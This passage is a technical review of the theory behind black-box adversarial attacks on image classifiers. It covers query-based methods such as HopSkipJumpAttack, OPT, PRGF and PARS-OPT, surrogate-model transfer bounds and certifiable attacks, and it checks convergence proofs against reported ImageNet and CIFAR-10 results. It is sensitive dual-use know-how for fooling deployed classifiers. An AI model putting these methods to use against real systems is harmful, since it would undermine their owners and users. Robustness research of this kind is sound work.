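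The attack nevertheless did well by the standards of 2018. On 250 ImageNet photographs, with δ = 0.05 and a limit of 50,000 queries, it made the network assign a randomly chosen wrong label 98.4 percent of the time. It used about 15,000 queries on average, or about 300 iterations of 50 queries each. An earlier attack based on similar gradient estimates, NES-PGD, succeeded 88 percent of the time with about 26,000 queries. The network's input images contain 268,203 numbers each. For images of that size, the theorem would require about 24 billion samples for 300 iterations, so it cannot explain the result.

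### Direct search

An attacker who can see the model's scores can also lower the loss without estimating a gradient. *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) reviews the theory of one such method, direct search. In each round, the attacker tries steps of the same length in a set of directions. If one of them lowers the loss by more than a fixed multiple of the squared step length, the attacker takes that step and doubles the step length. Otherwise the attacker stays put and halves it.

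This works if, whatever the gradient, the set contains a direction less than 90 degrees from steepest descent. The 2d directions that raise or lower a single pixel have this property, although the cosine of the angle to the closest one can be as small as 1/√d. When every direction fails at a short step length, smoothness implies that the gradient is small. Successful steps cannot continue forever, because each one lowers the loss by a minimum amount.

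For a smooth loss, Royer cites a bound of order d²/ε² queries for direct search to reach a gradient of length at most ε. Roberts and Royer proved in 2023 that trying directions in a random low-dimensional subspace at each step lowers this to order d/ε² with high probability. In the Frank-Wolfe theorem, the number of samples needed to bring the gap down to ε is proportional to d/ε⁴ if R and the other constants stay fixed. The direct-search and Frank-Wolfe results are not directly comparable, because basic direct search has no search region.

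In 2025, Royer and three co-authors extended direct search to curved sets, such as the sphere of images at exactly distance δ from x. Each step ends with a move back onto the sphere, so every image the attacker tries meets the distance limit. The bound has the same form as before. It limits the number of queries needed to reach an image where no direction along the sphere offers more than a small first-order improvement.

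Royer still calls the remaining dependence on dimension "not enough for adversarial attacks". A CIFAR-10 image, a standard small test picture, has 3,072 numbers, so d/ε² is 307,200 at ε = 0.1, before any constant factors. His tests on 75 such images allowed 30,720 evaluations each. He reduced the dimension by searching only for low-rank perturbations, which are described by far fewer numbers. Fixed directions did well for the lowest ranks, but random directions scaled better as the rank increased.

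### HopSkipJumpAttack: a direction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can learn from small changes to an input only when the input is near the border between two labels. Each round of HopSkipJumpAttack therefore begins with its binary search towards x, which ends at an image z just on the misclassified side of the border.

The attacker then queries z + hu for B random directions u and averages the directions, counting u as positive if the label is wrong and as negative if it is correct. A smooth border is almost flat at close range, so the wrong labels come from directions on one side of it. The average therefore points roughly perpendicular to the border, into the misclassified region. The attacker takes a step in that direction and starts the next round with another binary search towards x.

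Suppose the attacker of the four-pixel model starts from x with the last pixel darkened by 0.08, which is on the border at an l2 distance of 0.08 from x. The normal is the direction that darkens all four pixels equally. In round t the step length is the current distance from x divided by √t, so the first step is 0.08 long and darkens every pixel by 0.04. The binary search back towards x then reduces the total change to a third. The last pixel is now 0.04 darker than in x and the others about 0.013 darker, and the distance is 0.046. A second round reduces the distance to 0.042, close to the minimum of 0.04. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the normal exactly.

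Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated normal has little bias if the probe distance is small. With unlimited samples, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9M²h²d² / (8G²),

where M is again a smoothness constant and G is the length of the score gradient at the border. The error term grows with hd, so they set h to the current distance from x divided by d. This keeps the bias under control in any dimension. The binary search has to end much closer to the border than h, or nearly all the probes would return the same label. Their prescribed tolerance takes 26 queries per search for a photograph under the l2 norm and 35 under the l-infinity norm.

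The theorem applies to the average over unlimited samples, but the first round uses only 100. For a photograph, the angle between the resulting estimate and the normal to the border is typically nearly 89 degrees. Another theorem shows that subtracting the average answer reduces the noise when the samples fall unevenly on the two sides of the border, but it doesn't establish how many samples are enough to give a useful direction.

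A third theorem covers convergence by bounding the angle between the line from x to the border and the normal at the point where they meet. This angle is zero at a stationary point. In the four-pixel example, it is 60 degrees at the start and 30 degrees after one round. If the step length in round t is the current distance divided by t^q, with q between 1/2 and 1, then 1 minus the cosine of the angle is at most a constant times t^(q−1).

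The proof requires q to be between 1/2 and 1. After a step at a poor angle, the next binary search can shorten the distance by a fixed share of the step, though the curvature of the border can undo some of this, by an amount proportional to the squared step. When q is above 1/2, the squared steps have a finite sum, so curvature cannot keep cancelling the progress. When q is below 1, the steps have an infinite sum, so if the angle stayed poor, the distance would shrink to zero, which is impossible because x is not on the border.

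The printed proof unjustifiably infers that the terms of a convergent infinite sum shrink faster than 1/t, which is true for steadily decreasing terms but not in general. Without this inference, the argument still shows that the angle meets the stated rate in infinitely many rounds, though perhaps not in every round.

The convergence theorem also assumes two classes and an attacker who knows the exact gradient of the score. The paper has no convergence theorem for the attack as tested, which estimates the gradient from labels and uses a step length corresponding to q = 1/2, just outside the permitted range.

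The starting point also seems to matter. In the same 2019 tests, the median l2 distance on ImageNet after 20,000 queries was 0.84 when the attack could produce any wrong label and 10.95 when it had to produce a chosen one. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the arbitrary starting image used in the second case, from which the search "may be trapped in a bad local minimum".

### The OPT attack: distance as a score

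*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) turns the label-only problem into a score-based one. It defines g(θ) as the distance from x to the nearest misclassified image in direction θ. The paper's OPT attack looks for the direction with the smallest g. In the four-pixel model, g is 0.08 for darkening only the last pixel and 0.04 for darkening all four equally. It has no finite value for directions that brighten the image overall.

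The attacker measures the distance g by binary search and treats the result like a score. Each gradient sample compares g at θ with g at θ plus 0.005 times a random vector. The difference is then divided by 0.005, which magnifies any error in the two distances. If each is off by up to 0.001, the slope can be off by 0.4, so the distances must be very precise. For a distance near 1, binary search takes 14 queries to narrow a 1 percent range to a millionth, plus at least two to find the range. HopSkipJumpAttack uses only one query per random direction, but learns only which side of the border the queried point is on.

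Cheng and colleagues prove that the search converges to stationary points of g if the border is smooth and the attacker controls the measurement errors carefully. They describe their method as the first label-only attack with a guaranteed convergence rate. Unlike the HopSkipJumpAttack theorem, their proof does not assume that the attacker has exact gradients.

The smoothness condition can fail. If a small bulge of the misclassified region lies close to x, g can jump, because the distance along a direction that just touches the bulge may be much shorter than along a neighbouring direction that just misses it. Cheng and colleagues say only that g is usually continuous. They also found adversarial examples for gradient-boosted decision trees within 30,000 queries, but the theorem does not cover these models because their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces with sharp corners.

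### Recovering the signs of the gradient

Under an l-infinity limit, an attacker can ignore the size of the gradient's entries and use only their signs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step white-box attack, moves every pixel by δ in the direction that raises the target's classification loss. RayS, a label-only attack, searches for a similar pattern of signs. It flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, then smaller ones, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance to the decision boundary.

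Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, analyse this kind of search and propose a faster version, DPAttack. Their first theorem concerns random sign patterns. To find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ, with failure probability p, it is enough to draw

ln(1/p) · e^(C·d·ζ²)

patterns, where C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image with ζ = 0.1, p = 0.5 and C = 1, this comes to about 1.5 × 10¹³. For a photograph with d = 150,528, it is a number with more than 650 digits. Liu and colleagues respond that attacks don't need such close agreement. They cite experiments in which recovering the signs of the largest 20 to 30 percent of gradient entries gave success rates above 70 percent.

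A second theorem covers the block-by-block search in RayS. It assumes an upper bound on the largest gradient entry and some regularity conditions. The agreement between the final pattern and the gradient's signs is then at least the sum of the absolute gradient entries divided by that bound, times 1 − ϖ, where ϖ is the total loss from choosing wrong blocks over all rounds. The theorem does not bound ϖ, and the guarantee disappears once ϖ reaches 1. The guarantee is also weak when a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest.

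DPAttack starts from a pattern of signs that it computes without queries, based on how strongly different spatial frequencies vary in the original image. Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern agrees with the true gradient signs better than chance on average if a simplified statistical model of the gradient is accurate enough. The attack then flips whole runs of equal signs in the pattern instead of fixed blocks. If the true signs also come in coherent blocks and the starting pattern is slightly better than chance, the expected agreement after any number of queries is at least as high as with fixed blocks.

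The saving depends on how well the runs match the true blocks. Finding a block with fixed subdivisions takes about log₂(d/size) steps, or 17 for a single value in a photograph. With runs, the number of steps is proportional to the number of runs that overlap the block. Liu and colleagues measured this overlap for the largest 2 percent of gradient entries and found it was close to one. If each of those entries forms its own block, runs reduce the total from about 51,000 steps to about 3,000, ignoring constant factors.

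All five theorems concern agreement with the gradient's signs, and even perfect agreement only reproduces FGSM. In the Frank-Wolfe experiments, FGSM used the exact gradient but produced the chosen wrong label for only 1.2 percent of ImageNet images at δ = 0.05. Producing any wrong label is easier, but none of the theorems guarantees even that.

### A stationary point with the correct label

An example with one pixel shows how a search can converge without finding an adversarial example. Suppose the attacker may change the pixel's brightness by up to 3 steps in either direction, and a change of s steps gives the margin f(s) = s³ − 3s + 3. The target model misclassifies the image when f(s) is negative.

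| Change s | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin f(s) | −15 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 21 |

The slope at s = 0 is −3, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With small steps, the search settles at s = 1, where the slope and the Frank-Wolfe gap are both zero. The margin there is 1, so the label is still correct. Adversarial examples exist between s = −3 and about −2.1, but to reach them the attacker would have to get past s = −1, where the margin peaks.

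Adding 17 to the margin everywhere leaves every slope and the constants M, γ and Δ unchanged, so the search takes the same path and the theorem gives the same bound. But the lowest margin in the region is now 2, so the region contains no adversarial example. An argument that uses only slopes and differences in f therefore cannot prove that an attack succeeds.

HopSkipJumpAttack and OPT always end at a misclassified image, but they can fail by stopping too far from x. Suppose two points on the border are each the closest to x in their neighbourhood, one at a distance of 0.1 and the other at 0.5 on the opposite side of x. An attack that starts on the same side as the farther point can converge to it. If δ = 0.2, that attack has not found an adversarial example, although one exists.

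### The missing condition

Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe attack guarantees success if the Frank-Wolfe gap is at least some fixed κ > 0 at every correctly classified image in the search region. Any image the search reaches with a gap below κ must then be misclassified. The condition also ensures that an adversarial example exists, because the gap is zero at the image with the lowest margin in the region, so that image cannot have the correct label.

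The four-pixel model satisfies this condition for δ = 0.05, with κ = 0.12. The theorem then guarantees that the average smallest gap is below κ after roughly 110 iterations and 48,000 samples, although a single accurate step is enough. Limiting the probability of failure to 10 percent requires an average below κ/10, which takes about 100 times as many iterations and 10,000 times as many samples. The condition must fail for δ = 0.01 because every image in that region is "light".

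A convex margin function satisfies the condition if the region contains an image with a margin of −κ or lower. For convex functions, the Frank-Wolfe gap at z is at least f(z) minus the lowest value of f in the region. If z still has the correct label, that difference is at least κ.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition can take the place of convexity. It requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the amount by which f exceeds its minimum, for some μ > 0. Royer mentions query bounds for functions that satisfy it. Such a function need not be convex, but every stationary point is a global minimum. If the gradient has length at most ε, then f is within ε²/(2μ) of its lowest value, and the image is misclassified if that value is below −ε²/(2μ). The one-pixel curve violates the condition at s = 1, where the slope is zero but f is 16 above its minimum in the region.

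If the misclassified region is convex and comes within δ of x, its border has only one stationary point, the misclassified image nearest to x. A label-only attack that converges to a stationary point therefore finds a misclassified image within δ of x.

None of these conditions follows from smoothness, and checking them by brute force is infeasible. An attacker who knew M could in principle rule out correctly classified stationary points by querying a fine enough grid of images. But for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, even a grid with only two brightness levels per value contains 2^150,528 images.

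## Surrogates that supply a search direction

An attacker who has a surrogate can compute its gradient at any image without querying the target. If this gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's, it is a far better search direction than a random one. One measure of a surrogate's quality is ρ, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A surrogate with ρ = −1 would be as useful as one with ρ = 1, because the attacker can learn from one query along its gradient which way the target's score falls.

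In the four-pixel model, the target's gradient has equal entries for all four pixels. A surrogate that ignores the last pixel might have the gradient (1, 1, 1, 0). The angle between the two is 30 degrees, so ρ is about 0.87 and ρ² is 0.75.

### Combining the surrogate's direction with random ones

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) analyses PRGF, a score-based search that uses both kinds of direction and has four steps per iteration. (The OPT attack is by a different group, whose first author is also called Cheng.)

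1. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image z and scales it to length 1.
2. The attacker draws b random directions of length 1 and adjusts them so that they are perpendicular to the surrogate's direction and to each other.
3. The attacker queries the target at z and at a point a tiny distance away in each of the b + 1 directions. The differences give the slope of f in each direction.
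4. The attacker multiplies each direction by its slope, adds up the results and moves z against the sum.

This sum is the part of the target's gradient that lies in the space spanned by the b + 1 directions. Cheng and colleagues prove that no other combination of these directions makes a smaller angle with the gradient.

The expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

ρ² + b/(d − 1) · (1 − ρ²).

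The surrogate's direction captures a share ρ² of the gradient's squared length. The remaining 1 − ρ² lies in the other d − 1 dimensions, and b random directions in those dimensions capture b/(d − 1) of it on average. In the four-pixel example, the surrogate's direction and one random direction together capture an average of 0.75 + 0.25/3, or about 0.83, of the squared length, compared with 0.5 for two random directions.

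The difference is much larger for a photograph. With d = 150,528, 50 random directions and ρ = 0.1, the expected squared cosine is 0.0103, about 31 times the value without the surrogate (50/150,528, or 0.00033). This surrogate's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's, at an angle of 84 degrees, but one query along it adds as much to the expected squared cosine as queries along about 1,500 random directions.

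By the same formula, replacing one random direction with the surrogate's raises the expected squared cosine whenever ρ² is above 1/d. For a photograph, a cosine above 0.0026 is enough.

### From the squared cosine to a convergence rate

Let c be the expected squared cosine of the estimate and M the smoothness constant, as before. If the step is 1/M times the estimate, smoothness alone guarantees that one iteration lowers f on average by at least c/(2M) times the squared length of the gradient.

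Convexity enters at the next step of the proof. A smooth function can be nearly flat at a point far above its minimum, and the search would then make almost no progress. A convex function cannot, because its gradient is at least as long as the excess of f over its minimum divided by the distance to the minimum. Cheng and colleagues conclude that after n iterations the excess is on average at most

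2MR² / (c(n + 1)),

where R is the largest distance from the minimum to any point at which f is no higher than at the start. This form of the bound requires that c be a lower limit that holds in every iteration.

Suppose this bound is 20 iterations for an attacker with exact gradients (c = 1). With 50 random directions per iteration and no surrogate, the bound is about 60,000 iterations, or 3.1 million queries. With a surrogate whose cosine stays at 0.1, it is about 1,900 iterations, or 100,000 queries.

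The random directions use nearly all of those 100,000 queries but contribute only 3 percent of the expected squared cosine. An attacker who could be sure that the cosine would stay at 0.1 would do better to drop the random directions and finish in about 4,000 queries. They protect against a surrogate that stops being useful. Even if the surrogate's gradient becomes perpendicular to the target's, the estimate is about as good as one from random directions alone, and the attacker loses only one query per iteration.

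When the surrogate's quality varies, the theorem uses the average of 1/c over the iterations, so the bad iterations dominate the average. If the cosine is 0.1 in half the iterations and 0 in the other half, the bound improves by a factor of less than 2, compared with 31 if the cosine is 0.1 in every iteration.

If f is convex and its minimum is below zero, a search that approaches the minimum also finds a misclassified input. But Cheng and colleagues study minimisation without a search region, so that input may lie further than δ from x. A neural network's margin is also not usually convex.

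Without convexity, the single-step inequality still leads to a stationary point, as in the Frank-Wolfe proof. Over n iterations, the expected smallest squared gradient length is at most 2M/(cn) times the initial excess, again if c is a lower bound at every iteration. A surrogate with a reliable cosine of 0.1 therefore gives the same 31-fold improvement for smooth non-convex functions. A varying cosine is harder to handle because the surrogate might be accurate only where the gradient is already small. Cheng and colleagues leave this case to future work.

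Their experiments do not test the theorem with a surrogate network, and they rely on their own earlier experiments for surrogates in attacks. On mathematical functions of 256 variables, they used a distorted copy of the true gradient, which sped up the search considerably. In attacks on 500 images of handwritten digits, they replaced the surrogate's gradient with the estimate from the previous iteration. This lowered the median number of queries from 777 to 484 at the larger of the two step sizes they tried for both methods.

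### Hints that reduce noise without adding bias

The PRGF estimate is biased. In the photograph example, it contains the full slope along the surrogate's direction but on average only 1/3,000 of the gradient in every other direction. In *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Ryabchenko, Qian and Mou (2026) argue that no single step length suits both parts of the estimate. Their method, CV-ZOD, uses the surrogate's direction (the "hint") only to reduce the noise in an estimate that is correct on average.

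The attacker first measures the slope along the hint, which gives a rough guess m of the gradient. The attacker then draws a random vector u with independent normal entries, predicts from m how much f will change between z and z + hu, and queries the target to find the actual change. The estimate is

m + (actual change − predicted change) / h · u.

In the four-pixel model, the hint (1, 1, 1, 0) gives m = (1, 1, 1, 0). Only the last entry of m is wrong, so the estimate is m plus u₄ times u, where u₄ is the last entry of u. The average of u₄ times u is (0, 0, 0, 1), which supplies the entry missing from m. The mean squared error is 5, compared with 20 when m is zero. A useless hint would leave the error at 20 but would not change the average of the estimate.

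Statisticians call this technique a control variate, and Cheng and colleagues had already described a similar estimator in an appendix. Ryabchenko and colleagues add a convergence theorem for non-convex functions and a rule for choosing the step length. The noise is proportional to d(1 − ρ²), so the ideal step length is 1/M times the smaller of 1 and 1/(d(1 − ρ²)), up to a logarithmic factor. The attacker estimates the unknown quantities with extra queries, whose number grows only logarithmically with n.

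The theorem bounds the average squared gradient length at the returned image. The bound is inversely proportional to the sum of the ideal step lengths, up to a logarithmic factor. If all the hints are exact, the bound shrinks like 1/n, as it would for an attacker with exact gradients. If every hint is perpendicular to the gradient, the steps are d times shorter and the bound shrinks like d/n, the usual rate without hints. A bad hint therefore wastes some queries and loosens the bound by a logarithmic factor, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which hints are bad.

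A weak hint barely helps under this theorem. With ρ = 0.1, CV-ZOD's ideal step is only 1 percent longer than without a hint, whereas the PRGF bound improves 31-fold. CV-ZOD needs a cosine of 0.98, or an angle of about 10 degrees, for the same improvement. Its estimate keeps the full gradient on average, so it includes noise from all the directions that the hint misses, and this noise limits the step length.

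Occasional excellent hints have the opposite effect. If 1 percent of the hints are exact and the rest are useless, the sum of the ideal step lengths for a photograph is about 1,500 times larger than without hints. CV-ZOD therefore suits surrogates that are sometimes very accurate, while PRGF suits those that are always slightly better than chance.

The guarantee still covers only convergence to a stationary point, so the search may stop at a correctly classified image. It also assumes that the search is not restricted to a region, that f is smooth with a bounded gradient, and that the probes are extremely small. For a photograph and 1,000 iterations, h can be at most about 10⁻¹⁰ times the ratio of the gradient bound to M. If that ratio is 1, each probe changes a typical pixel by about 10⁻¹⁰, while one brightness step is 0.004.

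Ryabchenko and colleagues tested the method on simulations of fluids and molecules, not on adversarial attacks. In the fluid problem, which has 8,192 variables, the final error averaged 0.015 with hints and 0.026 without. In these runs they smoothed the step-length estimates over time, which the main theorem does not cover. When they instead made a fresh estimate at every step, as in the theorem, but used only two queries for each, the final error was 0.076, much worse than without hints.

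### PARS-OPT: surrogate directions from labels alone

A label-only attacker cannot measure the slope of a score. Xu, Cheng and colleagues instead minimise the OPT attack's g(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (AAAI 2026). Their attack, PARS-OPT, combines surrogates with momentum. ARS-OPT is a version without surrogates.

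The attacker first needs the gradient of the surrogate's distance function. The attacker cannot differentiate this distance directly because it comes from a binary search. Instead, the attacker finds the distance to the surrogate's boundary along θ, holds it fixed and computes how the surrogate's margin changes with θ. The result is proportional to the required gradient, and computing it requires no queries to the target.

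Each iteration then works as follows.

1. The attacker blends the current direction with a second vector, the momentum, to get a look-ahead direction.
2. For each of a set of random directions, one query shows whether a small turn that way brings the boundary closer or moves it further away. The attacker adds up the random directions with the corresponding signs.
3. The attacker measures the slope of the distance along this sum and along each surrogate's direction. These measurements require binary searches on the target.
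4. A biased estimate, similar to PRGF's, updates the current direction. An unbiased estimate, which scales up the random part, updates the momentum.

The biased estimate is enough for the current direction, because the proof only needs each step to shorten the distance. But the proof requires each estimate that the momentum accumulates over many iterations to be unbiased.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of PARS-OPT, the excess distance over the best direction shrinks like 1/n² after n iterations if the distance function is smooth and convex. They prove a slower rate of (ln n)/n for a variant of Sign-OPT, an earlier attack that uses the same signs without momentum. The PARS-OPT attack they ran estimates several quantities that the idealised version is given exactly.

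The convexity assumption is a much bigger problem, since it fails even for a linear classifier. In the four-pixel model, the l2 distance is 0.04 for darkening all the pixels equally and 0.08 for darkening only the last. Convexity requires a distance of at most 0.06 at the midpoint of any two vectors in these directions. But the distance depends only on a vector's direction, not its length. If the second vector is 50 times as long as the first, the midpoint is almost entirely a darkening of the last pixel, and its distance is 0.078. The same argument works for any two directions with different distances. The assumption therefore holds only if the boundary is equally far from x in every direction, which leaves nothing to optimise.

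Even if the theorem applied, its bound would be weak for the number of queries attackers use. With d = 150,528, 50 random directions and no surrogate, the bound takes at least 9,400 iterations to fall to half the initial excess. A surrogate with ρ = 0.1 reduces this to about 1,350 iterations, but these still require more than 67,000 queries for the signs alone. The improvement is about sevenfold rather than 31-fold because the unbiased estimate remains almost as noisy as before.

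The measured results are far better. Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on two classifiers, Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer. The table gives mean l2 distances after 10,000 queries for attacks that accept any wrong label, and after 20,000 for attacks that need a chosen one. Prior-OPT is an earlier attack that uses surrogates without this form of momentum. The suffix "-S" marks versions that draw random directions from a space of only 9,408 dimensions.

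| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, any wrong label | Swin, any wrong label | Inception-v4, chosen label | Swin, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| Prior-OPT | two | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
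| PARS-OPT-S | two | 3.45 | 3.85 | 8.33 | 4.80 |

When an attack can produce any wrong label, surrogates account for most of the improvement. On Inception-v4, momentum without surrogates is slightly worse than Sign-OPT. When the attack must produce a chosen label, momentum matters more, and surrogates help mainly early on. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, the mean distance was 43.9 with two surrogates and 65.5 without. By 20,000 queries, surrogates make little difference or worsen the results.

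ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, gives the best results when the attack must produce a chosen label. However, it restricts its search to a subspace. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a restriction rules out convergence to the true optimum, so the theorem does not cover this version either.

The surrogate's architecture also matters. On the Swin Transformer, when any wrong label counted as success, Prior-OPT reached 9.62 with only ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as its surrogate. This was hardly better than Sign-OPT. Adding ConViT, a transformer-based surrogate, lowered the figure to 4.90.

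Xu and colleagues also tested the attacks on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They counted an attack as successful if its l2 distance was below √(0.001d), or 12.3 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded in 19.4 percent of cases, ARS-OPT in 30.7 percent, Prior-OPT with two surrogates in 73.4 percent, and PARS-OPT with the same two surrogates in 78.8 percent.

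### How similar models must be for an attack to transfer

An attacker who relies on transfer alone does not search on the target, so the surrogate and target must agree much more closely. *TRS* (2021) gives bounds on the probability that an adversarial example transfers, for a randomly drawn image and a chosen wrong label.

The lower bound depends on σ, the smallest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. To succeed, the attack must move the image at least a distance a_S in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss for the chosen label. Moving the image a distance a_F along the target's own descent direction is enough to fool the target. The unit vectors in these two directions differ by at most √(2 − 2σ), so a perturbation of length δ makes at most δ√(2 − 2σ) less progress along the target's direction than along the surrogate's.

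If the attack always succeeds on the surrogate and both models classify every unaltered image correctly, the probability of transfer is at least

(a_S − a_F − δ√(2 − 2σ)) / (δ − a_F).

For example, let δ = 1, a_S = 0.9 and a_F = 0.3. If σ = 0.95, at least 41 percent of the examples transfer, but if σ is below 0.82, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Less smooth models need a larger allowance for curvature, which lowers a_S, raises a_F and weakens the bound.

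A perturbation of length δ cannot move an input more than δ in any direction, so a_S is at most δ. The bound can therefore be positive only if σ is above 0.5, which means the gradients are less than 60 degrees apart at every input and for every label. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 improves the PRGF bound by a factor of 31 but gives no guarantee of transfer.

Poor alignment does not prevent transfer, however. *TRS* illustrates this with two boundaries that zigzag in different directions but stay very close together. Their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, but an image that crosses one boundary by a small margin also crosses the other. The upper bound on transfer therefore also requires smoothness, which rules out such zigzags.

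That bound is the sum of the two models' average losses on ordinary images, divided by

ℓ − δB(1 + √((1 + σ′)/2)) − βδ².

Here ℓ is the lowest loss of either model for the chosen label on an unaltered image, B is an upper bound on the length of the gradients, β is the smoothness constant, and σ′ is the largest cosine between the gradients. The theorem requires this expression to be positive, so the images cannot include any that already belong to the chosen class, because they would make ℓ near zero.

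Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ is 5, δB is 1 and β is negligible. At most 6.7 percent of examples transfer if the gradients are identical, and at most 6.1 percent if they are perpendicular everywhere. Alignment hardly matters here because the perturbation is small compared with the loss it has to overcome, but it matters more for larger perturbations.

*TRS* uses the bounds to design a defence in which a group of networks votes on each image. The networks are trained to have smooth losses and perpendicular gradients. On CIFAR-10, the group classified 50.5 percent of images correctly under a 50-step white-box attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.01. A group trained for perpendicular gradients but not smoothness classified none correctly under the same attack. These results support the emphasis on smoothness, but they do not test the transfer bounds directly because the attacks targeted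 the whole group.

### What an attacker can measure by querying

An attacker who can see the target's scores can estimate ρ at the current image. Measuring the slope along the surrogate's direction takes two queries, one of them at the image itself. Averaging the squared slopes along random directions and multiplying by d gives an estimate of the squared length of the target's gradient. With 50 directions, this estimate is typically within about 20 percent. Dividing the squared slope along the surrogate's direction by it gives an estimate of ρ². PRGF already makes all of these queries, so estimating ρ needs no extra queries.

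When the attacker sees only labels, estimating each slope requires another distance measurement. Each measurement takes about 16 queries, so the same procedure takes more than 800 queries in total. PARS-OPT saves some of these queries by reusing its estimate of the gradient's length from the previous iteration.

The attacker learns ρ only for the images that the search has reached. The attacker can use these measurements to see whether the surrogate is improving or deteriorating during the search, but not to predict the total number of iterations in advance.

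The other constants are harder to determine. Finding two nearby images with very different gradients proves that M is large, but no finite number of queries can prove that it is small. The same applies to the cosine σ in the transfer bound. A single input where the gradients are more than 60 degrees apart makes the bound useless, and ruling out such an input would require checking every input.

Measuring the transfer rate is much easier. An attacker can make adversarial examples for 100 images on the surrogate and send each to the target, which estimates the rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The attacker can also check, without more queries, whether the surrogate agrees with the target on images already queried. *Contract and Conquer* bases its guarantee on this kind of agreement.

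## Certifiable attacks: a guaranteed probability of success

Counting how many adversarial examples transfer only estimates an attack's success rate. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, by Hanbin Hong and four co-authors (final version 2024), uses a similar count to guarantee a minimum rate. They add random noise to an altered image and prove, with high confidence, that the target misclassifies at least a certain share of the noisy copies. The attack needs only the target's predicted labels, and the guarantee holds for decision regions of any shape or smoothness.

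### The adversarial distribution

The attacker chooses an image x′, the centre, and a type of noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, each sample is x′ + ε, where ε adds an independent random amount to every pixel value. If y is the correct label of x, the samples form an adversarial distribution with threshold p when

P( F(x′ + ε) ≠ y ) ≥ p.

For the four-pixel model, let σ be 0.025, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the centre is x with every pixel darkened by 0.05, its sum is 1.88, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the border at 2, so the target labels 99.2 percent of the samples "dark". Darkening each pixel by only 0.03 reduces the share to 79 percent, and around x itself it is 5.5 percent.

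The definition contains no distance limit δ. With p = 5 percent, x itself would qualify as the centre, even though every image within 0.01 of x in the l-infinity norm is "light". Hong and colleagues try to keep the distance small but don't require it.

### From a count to a lower bound

The attacker can't compute the success probability exactly, so they estimate it by sending a batch of N random samples to the target and counting the misclassifications, k. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a lower bound q, the success probability at which k or more misclassifications would occur with probability α. If the true probability were lower than q, a count this high would be even less likely.

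If the target misclassifies all N samples, the lower bound q on the success probability is found by setting the probability of N successes in a row, q^N, equal to α. This gives q = α^(1/N). With N = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the attacker can state with 99.9 percent confidence that a new sample succeeds with probability at least about 0.993.

The 0.993 is a lower bound on how often fresh samples fool the target, and 99.9 percent is the confidence level of that bound. If the attacker repeated the 1,000 queries many times for the same centre, the calculated bound would be too high in at most one repetition in a thousand.

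If the target misclassifies 990 of 1,000 samples, the bound falls to about 0.976. Smaller batches give weaker bounds. A batch of 50 gives a bound of only 0.871 even if the target misclassifies every sample, so certifying p = 90 percent takes at least 66 samples. To certify p = 10 percent with a batch of 50, the target must misclassify at least 14 samples.

A bound above zero requires at least one misclassified sample, so the attacker already has a misclassified input before the guarantee applies. The guarantee adds information only about samples the attacker has not yet sent. That information could help an auditor who wants to know how often a model fails near a given input. Unlike the guarantee for binary search, this one holds for targets whose answers vary randomly, for example because they add noise to each input.

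*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that Clopper–Pearson bounds are conservative and that standard practice fixes the number of samples in advance. If an attacker kept adding samples until the bound looked good enough, the bound would no longer hold with the stated confidence. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because their bounds hold at every sample size simultaneously.

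Testing many centres also weakens the guarantee. Hong and colleagues allow up to 85 candidate centres in the first phase of the attack and test each at α = 0.001. If every candidate's success probability were just below p, the chance that at least one passed by luck could reach about 8 percent. A Bonferroni correction, which *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) mentions for a related estimate, would divide α by the number of tests. With 1,000 samples, all misclassified, correcting for 85 tests lowers the bound only from 0.993 to 0.989.

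### Finding a first centre

Hong and colleagues give two methods for finding a centre. The first uses a surrogate, a pre-trained network that turns images into features. The attacker alters x so that the surrogate's features for noisy copies of the altered image differ as much as possible from those for noisy copies of x. At first, the attacker can change each pixel by at most 3 brightness steps. Each time the batch test fails, the attacker raises this limit by 3 and tries again, so by the 85th attempt a pixel can take any value.

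The second method draws completely random images until one passes the test. It then runs a binary search between that image and x, testing a batch of samples around each midpoint.

Either method can fail to find a centre, in which case the algorithm abstains. No theorem bounds the probability of abstention, and no such bound could hold for every target, because a target that gives every image the same label has no adversarial distribution.

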